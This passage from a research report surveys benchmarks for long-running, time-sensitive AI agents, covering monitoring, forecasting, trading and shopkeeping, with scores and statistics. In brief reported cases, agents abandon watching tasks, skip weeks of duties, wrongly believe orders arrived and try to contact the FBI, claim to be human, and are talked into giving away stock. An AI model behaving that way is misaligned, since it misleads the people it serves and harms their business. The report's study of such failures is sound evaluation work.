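| EvoArena, software histories | Real changes to public code | A description of the next improvement | None in the main results |

Recorded changes are of more realistic kinds, but the choice of records can still make some kinds too common. BlindToChange uses deaths and departures from office because Wikidata has plenty of them. In EvoArena's software histories, 82% of the steps are in one programming language, Go.

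AGNI's paired design could also work with recorded changes. A researcher could draw updates at random from the release notes of widely used software, then run the same task before and after each one. Most updates wouldn't change the agent's plan, so the test would need many more tasks than AGNI did. But the share of updates that did change the plan would show how often an agent in ordinary use has to adapt.

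## Testing whether agents act at the right time

The read-only folder in AGNI's example stays read-only until the agent deals with it, but many changes in the world leave only a limited time to act. A warning that a price is about to move is useless once the price has moved, so an agent that interprets news perfectly still fails if it doesn't check in time. Checking constantly is expensive because each check usually requires another paid call to the model.

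If an agent checks for news at regular intervals, it sees each item after an average delay of half an interval. Over four weeks, checking every six hours takes 112 checks, with an average delay of three hours. Checking hourly cuts the delay to half an hour but takes 672 checks. An agent can avoid this trade-off only by working out when news is likely, or by having a program that uses less compute than a language model watch for it. A test of timing therefore has to record when the agent acted and how much compute it used while waiting.

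### What waiting costs

*SentinelBench* (Maldaner, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) measures the trade-off on 100 short monitoring tasks. The agent uses one of ten imitation websites, such as an email service or share-trading site, while a script plays out ten minutes of events. One task is to watch a list of trending songs and like any new one whose lyrics mention "subway".

The researchers gave the same models two tools for waiting. The first, sleep, pauses the agent for as long as it chooses. With the second, wait_for, the agent describes what it is waiting for, and ordinary software compares the page with an earlier copy once a second. The software calls the model only when something new appears.

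With GPT-5.4, the median task cost $1.17 with sleep and $0.23 with wait_for. When the researchers stretched the tasks to 40 minutes, the costs rose to $4.65 and $0.48. The cost with sleep grew in proportion to the task length because agents paused for only five or ten seconds at a time, or not at all. At that rate, a week of watching would cost nearly $1,200. The agent also completed fewer of the stretched tasks with sleep (56) than with wait_for (69). Its median reaction time was a little shorter with sleep (39 seconds, against 55), but these figures cover only the tasks it completed.

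SentinelBench's most distinctive feature is a set of 20 tasks that test patience directly. The awaited event never happens, and the agent passes only if it is still watching at the end. GPT-5.4 passed 95% of these tasks with wait_for and 70% with sleep. In some of the failures, it reported that it hadn't found the message it was waiting for and then stopped.

On tasks that require the agent to keep opening conversations or taking other actions, GPT-5.4 succeeded 50% of the time with wait_for and 60% with sleep, probably because wait_for watches only the page that is open. SentinelBench has no tasks in which the agent can miss its chance by acting late, such as buying a share if it dips below $500. Maldaner and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in *SentinelBench, a Benchmark for Long-Running Monitoring Agents*, a shorter account of the test.

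### ReLiveGym's eight tasks

*ReLiveGym* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) extends the waiting to weeks and uses recorded events. It replays news articles, Polymarket prices, market prices from three exchanges, US company filings and Reddit posts, all from March 2026 or later. The simulated clock moves only when the agent waits, not while it reads or thinks. Unlike in FutureSim, the agent can choose the minute it wakes.

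Each run has a spending limit and ends early if the agent reaches it. The agent gets an update on its spending every simulated day, and its instructions explain how it will be scored.

| Task | What the agent has to do | When it earns credit |
|---|---|---|
| News alerts | Warn that a prediction-market price is about to jump | Only in the 24 hours before the jump |
| Forecasts | Keep probabilities up to date on 60 yes-or-no questions | For as long as each question is open |
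| Settled questions | Say which of 60 questions events have already decided | Most at the moment of decision, less before or after |
| Popular posts | Pick Reddit posts that will get at least 50 comments in a day | In full at posting, falling to nothing after six hours |
| Daily digest | List ten popular posts from the day before | Once a day |
| Price check | Report the prices of three assets | Every hour |
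| Company filings | Enter the results of 33 companies in a web form | Before the stock market next opens |
| Broker duties | Protect each new trade and respond to demands for funds | Within two hours of a trade or four of a demand |

Forecasts get a time-weighted score much like FutureSim's. For settled questions, a correct claim gets less credit the further it is from the moment of decision. A claim *t* hours early gets e^(−t/12) and one *t* hours late gets e^(−t/48), so a claim 12 hours early gets the same credit (0.37) as one 48 hours late. The agent can make only one claim per question and can't withdraw it.

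The final score is F1, which combines precision (here, credit per claim) and recall (credit per decided question). If an agent earns total credit *C* from *n* claims when *d* questions were decided, the formula reduces to

F1 = 2*C* / (*n* + *d*)

Suppose events decide 27 questions and the agent makes 20 claims, of which 15 are right. It scores 30/47, or 0.64, if those 15 are exactly on time, but only 0.23 if they are all two days late. GPT-5.6 Luna, one of OpenAI's cheaper models, had the best average on this task, at 0.20. A score that low could mean that most claims were wrong or that most were right but late, so an evaluator should also report how many claims were right, regardless of timing.

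The instructions for the popular-posts task are flawed. They tell the agent that it is scored on time-weighted recall, under which a bad pick only uses up one of its ten daily picks. But Jin and colleagues report an F1 score, which also penalises bad picks. An agent that filled every slot, as the instructions encourage, could lose points for doing so.

### Alerts that count only before the price moves

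In the news-alert task, the agent watches eight Polymarket markets for four weeks. In each alert, the agent names a market, the direction it expects the price to jump, and a news article as evidence. The alert lasts 24 hours or until the price jumps, and the agent can have only one active alert per market. The agent earns credit only if the price then jumps in the stated direction. A jump is an unusually large price move for that market, and the researchers date its start to the minute. There were 88 jumps across three four-week periods.

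One market was on whether the US Federal Reserve would make no interest-rate cuts in 2026. Its price jumped on March 2 and again on March 3, then dropped on March 6 after a US jobs report. In one run, GPT-5.6 Luna used sleep and mostly woke once a day. It caught the first jump, had no active alert for the second, and was predicting a rise when the price dropped. In another run, it wrote a program that checked for relevant headlines every half hour, and caught all three moves with two false alarms.

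A stronger model, GPT-5.6 Terra, once slept until 13:40 on the day of the jobs report and issued an alert one minute before the price fell. Jobs reports normally come out at 13:30 by that clock, so the agent had probably seen the result and only had to issue the alert before the market reacted. The clock stops while the agent works, so it had unlimited time to read and decide. In real use, a two-minute delay would have made the alert worthless. Agents also rarely planned around the report. In the repeated runs of Luna and Terra, they did so in one run with sleep, three with programs and none with scheduled jobs.

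Scores on this task were low. The best average was 16.8 out of 100, from Terra when woken on a schedule. An agent that kept an alert standing in every market at all times and guessed the direction would issue about 700 alerts, catch about half of the 88 jumps, and score about 11, with about 15 useless alerts for every good one. Many of the tested combinations of model and waking method scored no higher.

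### Three ways of waking

Jin and colleagues compared three ways for an agent to decide when to act. With sleep, it names a duration and wakes when the time is up. With a watcher, it writes a program that monitors the data and wakes the model when some condition holds. With scheduled jobs, it wakes at fixed times that the researchers set, such as every six hours for news alerts, and it can add times of its own. These are the scores averaged over all eight models, on a scale where 100 is perfect:

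| Task | Sleep | Watcher | Scheduled jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| News alerts | 10 | 9 | 12 |
| Forecasts | −7 | −3 | −20 |
| Settled questions | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| Popular posts | 33 | 34 | 27 |
| Daily digest | 92 | 92 | 99 |
| Price check | 68 | 88 | 85 |
| Company filings | 28 | 50 | 55 |
| Broker duties | 54 | 47 | 63 |

Scheduled jobs did best on most of the routine tasks. Agents using sleep sometimes skipped whole days of filings or broker duties. Part of this advantage exists because the researchers set the schedule, while the other agents had to decide for themselves when to act.

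Seven of the eight models scored lower at forecasting on a schedule than with sleep. (On this task, always giving the overall frequency of "yes" scores 0, and always answering 50% scores −56.) Scheduled agents woke most often and kept pushing their probabilities towards 0 or 100%, so they made many confident mistakes. GPT 5.5 showed the same tendency in FutureSim when Goel and colleagues froze the archive. Each extra waking gives an agent another chance to change a forecast without good reason, so checking more often can make its forecasts worse as well as cost more. The comparison between schedules and sleep uses only 35 resolved questions from one month.

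Watchers suited tasks that a program can do alone. On the hourly price check, Terra scored 100 and spent only $0.23 on model calls. Luna spent $0.01 but averaged 74, with large differences between runs. On news alerts, watchers helped Luna and Terra but hurt several other models. MiniMax-M3, for example, scored 4.4 with a watcher and 12.1 with sleep.

The best method also depends on the model, and repeated runs of the same combination vary widely, so these results don't support recommending one method everywhere.

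In ReLiveGym, the simulated clock delivers each wake-up when it is due. Real schedulers can fail, and *The Agent Board* (2026) proposes WaitBench to test for this. WaitBench keeps the model fixed and varies the harness, sends events early, late or twice, and checks whether each wake-up arrives exactly once.

### Bad habits that last for weeks

Some agents in ReLiveGym started well but later stopped acting on schedule. In one daily-digest run, Claude Haiku 4.5 worked normally for a week, slept for three weeks, and tried to deliver all the missing digests on the last day. It still had its instructions, because the harness always keeps them in the context window. In another run, the agent missed deliveries because it had decided to wait for the comments to settle.

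Other agents chose a poor routine at the start and kept it. On popular posts, agents using sleep often stayed close to their first interval, and their weekly median interval changed by less than an hour. A run of Qwen3.7 Plus that woke every 12 hours scored 5.5, compared with 38 for runs that woke every six hours.

The interval explains only part of that difference. If posts arrive evenly and the agent picks the right ones each time it wakes, those posts earn an average credit of 0.5 with six-hour intervals and 0.25 with 12-hour ones. The longer interval would therefore at most halve the score, but the score fell by a factor of seven. The agent may also have favoured older posts that already had many comments, which are the safest picks but earn nothing after six hours. An agent reviewing its results could have noticed either problem within a day or two.

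### Using the results to improve

Jin and colleagues tested two ways of helping agents learn from their results. The first, outcome memory, adds a daily record of what the agent did, what happened and how many false alarms it raised. They tried it with Luna and Qwen3.7 Plus under each of the three waking methods. On popular posts, it raised the average score in five of the six model-method combinations. For example, Qwen's score on a schedule rose from 39 to 55. On news alerts, it helped a little with the sleep method but lowered both models' scores on a schedule.

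The second method starts three copies of the agent and, each day, accepts only the actions of the copy that has done best so far. The researchers drop weaker copies on days 2 and 7 to save money. The method raised the average on popular posts in all six combinations, although the gain was under one point for Luna on a schedule. With sleep, Luna rose from 43 to 49 and Qwen from 24 to 32. The method did not consistently help on news alerts. It cost 1.6 times as much on average.

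The difference between the tasks makes sense because running several copies helps when some of them adopt a bad routine early and the results reveal it quickly. Reddit comments reveal it within hours. An agent forecasting a March election gets no such feedback in January, so running several copies would help little.

In a smaller experiment on news alerts, the researchers had a coding agent rewrite Luna's harness every three days. When the stronger GPT-5.6 Sol did the rewriting, the score rose from 11.2 to 13.3, a gain smaller than the variation between runs. When Luna rewrote its own harness, the score fell to 7.3. Luna had replaced the model's judgement with rigid rules, including 47 patterns copied from the headlines of past jumps, and these didn't generalize to the next few days.

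### When thinking takes time

ReLiveGym's frozen clock is a reasonable simplification for a daily digest, but not for Terra's one-minute lead on the market. In *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026), the clock runs while the model generates text, so an agent can miss a deadline by thinking for too long. In one of its phone-app scenarios, the agent messages the user's colleagues to ask who is ordering a cab, and has to order one itself if nobody replies within three minutes. *ARE* (2025), an earlier paper on the same test, describes both time-dependent actions like this one and actions that depend on an event.

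More reasoning made GPT-5 better at ordinary tasks and worse at timed ones:

| GPT-5's reasoning setting | Ordinary multi-step tasks | Timed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 31.9% | 5.2% |
| Low | 52.7% | 2.3% |
| High | 69.2% | 0.0% |

When Froger and colleagues stopped counting the time spent generating text, GPT-5's success on timed tasks at the high setting rose from 0% to 34.4%. Slowness therefore explains the agent's failures on about a third of the tasks, but it failed the rest anyway. Some of those remaining failures may come from the harness, which allows only one action at a time, although a few scenarios require several at once.

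These models are from 2025, and faster ones may do much better. The score also depends on server speed, so it can change even when the model hasn't. An evaluator could add the same realism to a replay by moving its clock forward by the time each response takes, but this would make the test harder to repeat exactly.

### A whole working day

*ORGWorld* (Wong, 2026), the most recent test, simulates 56 companies, each with a nine-hour workday, nine business systems, a handbook and 15 simulated colleagues. The agent has routine duties and a project with parts that only colleagues can complete. New events keep arriving, so the agent has to ask for help early enough, follow up, and reorder its other work. Unlike the other tests, ORGWorld measures whether an agent can meet deadlines that depend on colleagues while keeping up with the rest of its work.

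Software checks the results, the time limits and a list of prohibited actions. A day counts as solved only if the agent fulfils every duty and does nothing prohibited. Claude Fable 5.2 solved 69.6% of the days (39 of 56) and Gemini 4 Carbon 55.4% (31 of 56), while 13 of the 18 models solved under 20%. With so few days, the gap between the top two could be due to chance.

As with EvoArena's series of tasks, the all-or-nothing rule understates how well agents handle individual duties. With 20 independent duties a day, an agent would need about 98% accuracy on each duty to solve 70% of days. The rule suits an employer who wants to leave an agent unsupervised, but it doesn't show whether an agent failed because of timing or for some other reason. To tell these apart, an evaluator would need to know when each missed duty arose, when the agent first saw it, and when the agent acted. A long delay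 before the agent saw the duty means it wasn't looking, while a long delay between seeing the duty and acting means it was slow to respond.

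## Running the agents and interpreting their scores

In FutureSim's main experiment, Goel and colleagues ran five agents through the three simulated months, three times each, at the highest reasoning setting. GPT 5.5, run in Codex, did best, with an accuracy of 24.8%. Its Brier skill score was above zero, the score for submitting nothing, from the first day. Claude Opus 4.6 started with worse forecasts and improved as news arrived. The agents built on open-weight models (DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM 5.1 and Qwen3.6 Plus) finished with skill scores below zero.

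Those three behaved differently during the run. DeepSeek revised almost every forecast and made up much of its initial deficit against GLM, which revised least. Qwen's Brier skill score fell during the simulation because it became more confident in forecasts it had already made. Its overall score also understates how poor its forecasts were, because it answered only 36.7% of the questions and the rest count as zero. Its average on the questions it answered was 2.7 times as far below zero.

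The FutureSim team has since tested newer models and reported in June 2026 that GLM-5.2 did no better than GLM-5.1. Claude Fable 5 made strong first forecasts but revised them little, and it did no better than GPT 5.5 on the questions that resolved in February and March. The team described Fable 5 as contaminated, meaning its training data apparently covered some of the outcomes, so its strong first forecasts may be partly due to memorization.

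The current leading models can't be tested fairly on this version of FutureSim because their training cutoffs fall after its last question. FutureSearch, a company that builds forecasting agents, lists the cutoffs as April 2026 for GPT-6 Astra and May 2026 for Claude Opus 5. The 25% is therefore a result for agents from the spring of 2026.

### Forecast-Dojo's twelve models

Forecast-Dojo compares more models, all with the same tools. Ye and colleagues ran each model four times on the same 230 events. The table gives Brier scores, where lower is better, and the accuracy of the top answer when the agent had both research tools and a notebook.

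| Model | No tools | Research tools | Tools and notebook | Accuracy with notebook |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.650 | 0.554 | 0.546 | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.698 | 0.564 | 0.571 | 57.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.708 | 0.586 | 0.583 | 52.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.762 | 0.603 | 0.598 | 53.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.725 | 0.589 | 0.605 | 50.9% |
| GLM-5 | 0.731 | 0.625 | 0.632 | 50.0% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 0.758 | 0.654 | 0.640 | 47.2% |
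| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.759 | 0.639 | 0.643 | 48.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.773 | 0.637 | 0.658 | 48.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.805 | 0.655 | 0.666 | 47.7% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 0.882 | 0.695 | 0.688 | 44.9% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.896 | 0.699 | 0.696 | 43.0% |

Market prices on the same dates scored 0.498, with an accuracy of 64.5%, and no model matched them on either measure. Giving every outcome equal probability scores 0.771, and the best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, closed about 82% of the gap between that score and the market's. With tools, all five proprietary models beat all seven open-weight ones.

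Some of the difference in scores between models may come from how often they use the tools. In a separate experiment, Ye and colleagues tested a small Qwen model that made only 1.4 tool calls per forecast and scored 0.924, far worse than equal probabilities would. They then trained it on recordings of a larger Qwen model researching earlier events. Afterwards it made 3.7 calls per forecast and scored 0.749. The training could also have taught it to choose better probabilities, so more searching may explain only part of the gain.

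### How much the harness contributes

Goel and colleagues ran their five agents a second time with five additions to the harness:

1. After each tool call, the agent sees how much of its context window is left.
2. It keeps its notes as named entries in a structured memory, not as loose files.
3. Each question has its own note of up to 1,000 characters, separate from general lessons about forecasting.
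4. The agent has to update its notes before it can end the day, because the harness then clears its context.
5. The instructions set out a daily routine, starting with the questions that resolve the next day.

With these additions, the agents that had started below zero finished above it. The finding that open-weight models do worse than abstaining therefore applies only to their standard harnesses. Claude Opus 4.6 also gave better-calibrated probabilities than in Claude Code, its developer's own harness. The researchers chose the additions by testing an older DeepSeek model on questions from May to August 2025, so they didn't tune the harness to the test questions.

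They tested the five additions as a package, so it's unclear how much each contributed. In the standard harnesses, the agents' instructions also differed, because DeepSeek and Qwen needed extra prompts to keep updating. With such prompts, the test measures how well an agent works when reminded, not whether it keeps working unprompted. Both are worth measuring, but readers need to know which one a score reflects.

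Forecasting contests show a similar pattern. Metaculus' *FutureEval forecasting bot maker survey*, which covered 39 developers who had entered forecasting agents in its autumn 2025 tournament, concluded that harness choices matter much more when everyone uses frontier models. This is partly arithmetic, because once the models are nearly equal, the remaining differences between entries must account for more of the gap in scores.

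According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of 11 analyses, capping extreme probabilities was the habit that best separated the more successful prize winners from the rest (a correlation of 0.48). A cap can be added with one line of code and doesn't require any understanding of the news. It probably helps more at Metaculus, which uses logarithmic scores, than it would in FutureSim.

### Memory

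Memory was the only addition that Goel and colleagues tested separately. When they removed the agents' ability to write and retrieve notes, all three models they tried did worse. In the transcripts, when a search found only weak or old evidence, agents with notes tended to keep a sensible forecast, while agents without notes reasoned from scratch and drifted towards a plausible but unsupported answer.

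This comparison probably overstates the benefit of note-taking. The improved harness clears the context every day, so an agent without notes starts each morning with only its past forecasts. A standard harness would at least keep a summary of earlier work.

Forecast-Dojo's notebook helped only six of the 12 models, and some of those improvements may not reflect better forecasting. All three models that produced unusable answers more than 5% of the time without a notebook are among the six that improved. For GPT-5.5, the notebook worsened the score by 0.007, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

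The two results are compatible because a FutureSim agent has more to write down. It tracks hundreds of questions and learns the answers to many of them along the way, whereas a Forecast-Dojo notebook covers one question, usually for three dates, and never includes an outcome.

The notebook's clearer benefit was lower cost. For the five proprietary models, it cut the cost per forecast by 8% to 33%, with a median of 24%. The savings came mostly after the first forecast and were largest when little new evidence had appeared, presumably because agents didn't repeat research they had already done.

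### Reasoning effort

Goel and colleagues also ran GPT 5.5 at all five of its reasoning settings. Accuracy and the Brier skill score both improved with more reasoning up to the second-highest setting, then levelled off. With reasoning switched off, the Brier skill score was far below zero, while accuracy fell less. The agent could often still name a reasonable answer, but it was bad at judging how likely that answer was. Where the researchers could read a model's reasoning, much of it was about choosing the probability.

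At higher settings the agent also made many more tool calls, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of thinking from the effect of searching. Among the five agents, GPT 5.5 took the most actions (about 4,000 per run) and Qwen3.6 Plus the fewest. Claude Opus 4.6 took about as many actions as DeepSeek V4 Pro but scored much better, so the number of actions alone doesn't explain the scores.

### How much of a difference is chance

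Suppose an agent would get 25% of all possible questions of this kind right. On a random sample of 330, its score has a margin of error of

1.96 × √(0.25 × 0.75 / 330) = 0.047

or 4.7 percentage points either way, 95% of the time. If two agents answered separate samples of this size, the margin for the difference between them would be about 6.6 points.

Agents in FutureSim answer the same questions, which makes comparisons more precise. Only the questions that one agent gets right and the other gets wrong affect the difference in accuracy. The four best models are separated by only 68 of the 330 questions, so any two of them differ on at most 68, and the margin of error on their difference in accuracy is at most about 4.9 points. If two agents differed on 40 questions, with one right on 26 of them and the other on 14, the first would lead by 3.6 points. Two equally good agents would produce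 a split at least that uneven about 8% of the time.

Counting how many models answered each question correctly gives a rough idea of how secure GPT 5.5's lead is. In the improved harness, exactly one model was correct on 35 questions, two on 17, three on 16 and all four on 33, for a total of 249 correct answers. If GPT 5.5 gave about 82 of them, as it did in its standard harness, the other three averaged about 56, or 17%. A lead of eight percentage points over that average is unlikely to be due to a lucky choice of questions. The order of the other three is much less certain.

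These calculations ignore differences between runs of the same agent. Goel and colleagues try to include them with a bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the data many times. Each time, they draw 330 questions at random, allowing repeats, then pick one of the agent's runs at random for each question and average the scores. They leave out questions that the agent didn't answer in every run. The shaded bands on their graphs show one standard deviation of these averages, so a 95% range would be about twice as wide.

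Picking a run separately for each question hides differences that affect a whole run. Suppose an agent's three runs scored 20%, 25% and 30% because it fell into a bad routine in one run and a good routine in another. Nearly every resample would mix the three runs and score near 25%, so the band would be no wider than if every run had scored exactly 25%. Resampling whole runs as well as questions would capture these differences, although three runs are too few to give a reliable estimate.

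Related questions cause a similar problem. If several questions concern the same war, an agent that misjudges it will miss several at once. Suppose the questions come in groups of five, with a correlation of 0.3 between an agent's results within each group. The 330 questions then carry about as much information as 150 independent ones, and the 4.7-point margin grows to 6.9.

Ye and colleagues deal with this by resampling whole events, keeping all the forecasts on each event together. Their 12 models each made 3,188 forecasts, but on only 230 events. Treating the forecasts as independent could make the margins of error up to 3.7 times too narrow.

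### When runs differ more than models

Differences between runs are largest in ReLiveGym. Jin and colleagues took the five strongest models on each task and divided the variation in scores among the model, the waking method, the combination of the two, and repeated runs of the same combination. Repeated runs accounted for the largest share on every task. The model's share was 44% on settled questions, 21% on forecasts and 15% on broker duties. Leaving out the three weakest models understates the differences between models, but a buyer would mostly be choosing among the strong ones.

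GPT-5.6 Terra, for example, averaged 64 out of 100 on broker duties with scheduled jobs, with a standard deviation of 28 points between runs. If that average comes from three runs, its 95% confidence interval extends about 69 points either way, which covers the whole scale.

Jin and colleagues distinguish luck on single decisions, such as whether to issue one alert, from habits that last for a whole run, such as sleeping too long. A longer test averages out the luck, but averaging out the habits requires more runs. Forecast-Dojo's scores may be so much steadier because each forecast starts in a fresh conversation, which gives a bad habit little chance to persist. The standard deviation between its complete repeats with tools was at most 0.019 on the Brier scale. A FutureSim run is more like a ReLiveGym run, since one agent works through three months without a restart.

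If each agent's scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, an evaluator needs about 16 runs per agent to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 10 points between two agents. Jin and colleagues ran each combination three to six times and sensibly don't rank individual combinations.

### Failures in the transcripts

Some failures recur across runs and can be found by reading the logs.

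**Anchoring** is staying too close to an earlier forecast. The clearest evidence comes from the experiment that gave every agent the same bad starting forecasts. No agent's score recovered to zero.

**Overconfidence** is the easiest failure to count. GPT 5.5 gave its top answer a probability of at least 0.5 in 27.4% of its wrong final forecasts, or about 68 questions, including about 23 where it gave 0.75 or more. These mistakes lowered its average Brier skill score by at least 0.07. GLM 5.1 gave a probability of 0.5 or more to only 3.7% of its wrong answers, but it still did poorly because it rarely revised its forecasts.

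**Treating old notes as fact** is harder to detect. An agent might write in January that a party will probably back Balendra Shah, then read the note in February as if the party had already endorsed him. Goel and colleagues saw this in agents built on several models but don't say how often it happened. Storing the source and date with each claim, so that the agent can check it again, may be a better solution than removing notes, since notes improve scores overall.

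**Abstaining** on questions an agent is unlikely to get right lowers its accuracy but barely changes its Brier skill score. If its best guess has a 10% chance of being right, reporting that guess with 10% confidence earns only 0.01 on average. An overconfident agent may even score higher by abstaining. An agent loses more if it never returns to a question after the news has made it easy, and Qwen3.6 Plus may have lost many points this way.

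### Comparisons with market prices

Some FutureSim questions had a matching market on Polymarket, so Goel and colleagues could compare the agents' forecasts with prices on the same days. GPT 5.5 was ahead of the market at times on the Super Bowl, where traders exchanged about $700 million, and on Portugal's presidential runoff. But it did much worse than the market on a Grammy award and on the election in the British constituency of Gorton and Denton. Claude Opus 4.6 followed GPT 5.5 closely but was usually slightly worse.

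The researchers suggest that leading the market could be very profitable. A few examples are weak evidence that an agent leads the market, because an overconfident agent will often seem to be ahead. Suppose the market correctly gives a team a 60% chance of winning, and the agent gives it 75%. The agent will seem to have been ahead whenever the team wins, which is 60% of the time, but its average squared error is 0.263, worse than the market's 0.240.

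Forecast-Dojo's comparison is stronger because it covers 230 events selected without regard to how the agents did. GPT-5.5's best Brier score there was 0.564, well behind the market's 0.498. It would be surprising if the same model could beat Polymarket in general.

### Agents that see each other's forecasts

Goel and colleagues showed three copies of DeepSeek V3.2 the group's average forecast from the day before. These copies' forecasts moved closer together over the simulation, while the forecasts of copies running alone moved further apart.

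Agreement of this kind can improve individual agents' scores without improving their average forecast. The average forecast scores at least as well as the separate forecasts do on average, so agents tend to gain by moving towards it. Anyone who wants to combine several agents' forecasts should therefore collect them before the agents see one another's.

The copies that shared forecasts were slightly more accurate than those running alone, but they were already ahead on the first day, before they had shared anything. The researchers suggest that being told about competitors may have made the copies try harder. With only three copies, chance is at least as likely an explanation. An evaluator also can't treat copies that share forecasts as independent runs when calculating error bars.

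### What the runs cost

Repeating runs is affordable only with cheaper models. Sixteen FutureSim runs would cost about $800 with DeepSeek V4 Pro and $2,400 with Qwen3.6 Plus, before grading. In Forecast-Dojo, GPT-5.5 cost $5.85 per forecast without a notebook and $3.90 with one. At those prices, one pass through all 797 forecasts costs about $4,700 without a notebook or $3,100 with one, and the four passes that Ye and colleagues made cost about $18,600 or $12,400. These figures leave out failed attempts that the researchers discarded and retried.

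ReLiveGym was cheaper because it used inexpensive models and set a spending limit. It excluded GPT-5.6 Sol and other strong models when a cheaper model from the same family had already used up $20 in a single run. GPT-5.6 Luna's four-week news-alert runs cost an average of $4.84 with sleep and $10.81 with scheduled jobs.

When agents have a spending limit, their scores depend partly on the price of the model. The same budget buys ten times as many tokens from Luna as from Terra. On the popular-posts task with scheduled jobs, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 4 out of 100, partly because it ran out of money after an average of only 23% of the month. But across all the combinations of model and waking method, spending and score were almost unrelated.

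### What to disclose

Anyone who publishes scores from a replay should report:

- **The exact agent.** This includes the model, the version of the harness, the reasoning setting, and any prompts that only some agents received. Epoch AI's *BTF 3*, a page of results from FutureSearch's forecasting test, lists the same model separately for each harness.
- **The model's training cutoff and the checks for leakage.** FutureSearch marks the result for Claude Opus 5 because of its late cutoff. It found no leaked outcomes but warns that fresher knowledge may still have helped.
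- **The score of every run**, including runs that crashed or ran out of money.
- **How the error bars were calculated.** Readers need to know whether they show one standard deviation or a 95% range, and whether the resampling kept runs and related questions together.
- **How many questions the agent answered**, how many answers were unusable, and what score those received.
- **Accuracy and a probability score**, with the results for abstaining, equal probabilities and, where one exists, the market on the same dates.
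- **The cost per run and any spending limit**, with the number of runs that reached it.
- **Every forecast with its date**, so that others can rescore the results or compare two agents question by question.

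## What a score says about real deployment

Suppose a company wants an agent to follow politics in the countries where it has factories and warn it when the risks change, and the developer cites a good score in a news replay. That score is a reason to buy the agent only if it would do as well on next year's events as on last winter's, and the job resembles the test in the ways that affect performance. The agent also has to keep working well once people depend on it, argue with it and sometimes lie to it. The best evidence on these points comes from trading, shops and customer service.

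### From past events to future ones

*FORESIGHT-9* (Luo, Hong and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the agents that do best in a replay of the past also do best in the years that follow. Waiting for real data would have taken a decade, so the study uses nine invented futures. Each begins with the same real market data up to July 2026 and runs to the end of 2035 through a crisis such as a nuclear test, a bank run or a blockade of the Strait of Hormuz. A team of AI agents wrote the scenarios and set the prices at the end of each stage, and software filled in the daily prices between those points with random variation.

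The researchers built four agents by pairing each of two harnesses, FactorMiner and AlphaCrafter, with each of two models, GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Flash. Every ten trading days, each agent could move its money among 15 investments, including stock indices, commodities and cryptocurrencies. Each agent kept a library of formulas for predicting which investments would do best, and revised it as new prices arrived. For the comparison with the past, the researchers froze each agent's strategy as of July 2026 and replayed 2020–2026 with it.

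| Agent | Rank in the replay | Median rank in the nine futures | Futures in which it came first |
|---|---|---|---|
| FactorMiner with DeepSeek | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| AlphaCrafter with Terra | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| FactorMiner with Terra | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| AlphaCrafter with DeepSeek | 4 | 2 | 3 |

The median rank correlation between the replay and the nine futures was −0.8, so the futures typically ranked the agents in nearly the reverse of the replay's order. With only four agents, though, a random order gives a correlation of −0.8 or lower one time in six. The futures also aren't independent tests, because they use the same agents and were built the same way. Each agent ran only once in each future.

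The agents had also developed their strategies on the same years the replay covered, so they could score well by fitting the past. FutureSim's questions resolve after the models' cutoffs, which removes most of this advantage. FORESIGHT-9 therefore gives good reason not to choose a trading agent by its results on data it learned from, but it is only weak evidence about replays of events the agent hasn't seen.

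Its comparison with simple rules is more useful. The agents made money in 35 of the 36 runs, but a rule that split the money equally among the 15 investments and rebalanced every ten trading days beat them in 31 runs, with an average return of 70.2%. A rule that put more money into less volatile investments also beat them in 31 runs. Neither rule learns anything. The size of the rules' advantage may be misleading, because buying equal amounts without rebalancing returned only 22.0%, and Luo and colleagues warn that their way of constructing prices may favour regular rebalancing. Even so, without the comparison, the agents' profits would have looked like evidence of skill.

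One run also shows that an agent can keep earning after it stops adapting. In the energy crisis, AlphaCrafter with DeepSeek returned 86.3%, its best result in any of the futures. By the end, its library of formulas was empty and its holdings had drifted towards an equal split. The equal-split rule returned 93.2% in the same future. The breakdown was not visible in the final balance. Luo and colleagues found it by comparing the agent's library, stated strategy and actual holdings.

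### A simulated shop and a real one

Few tests have a real-world counterpart close enough for comparison. An exception is *Vending-Bench*, which the AI testing company Andon Labs built before it helped Anthropic open a real shop.

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) describes a simulation in which an agent starts with $500 and pays $2 a day to operate a vending machine. The agent finds wholesalers, orders stock by email and sets prices. GPT-4o writes the wholesalers' replies, using facts about real companies. A formula simulates the customers, calculating each day's sales from the prices, the range of products, the day of the week, the season and the weather.

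Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished the simulation with an average of $2,218 in cash and inventory over five runs. The one person who tried the task, for five hours, finished with $844. Anthropic's *Project Vend* reports that a newer model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, later ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month and lost money, partly because employees talked it into selling tungsten cubes well below cost. The simulation couldn't have predicted this, because it used a formula to determine what customers bought, and no customer could ask for a discount.

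The simulation did predict that agents would sometimes become confused about their situation. In one simulated run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet mistakenly thought its orders had arrived, decided to close the business, and then tried to contact the FBI because the $2 daily fee continued. In the real shop, the agent claimed for a while to be a human wearing a blue blazer.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the shop's second phase, which used newer models and largely eliminated loss-making weeks. Anthropic credits better tools and a procedure that made the agent check prices and delivery times before quoting them. But it changed the model, tools and instructions together, so we can't tell from the results how much each helped. Anthropic also added a second agent as chief executive to impose discipline. Measuring only discounts would have made this look like a success, because they fell by about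 80%, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and both gave up the full value of the sale.

Customers could still fool the agents. One employee claimed that a whole department had voted for a particular name for the chief executive, and the shopkeeper agent accepted the claim without evidence. It then announced that a member of staff had been elected to run the business. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) reports that *Wall Street Journal* reporters talked the agent into giving away its entire stock.

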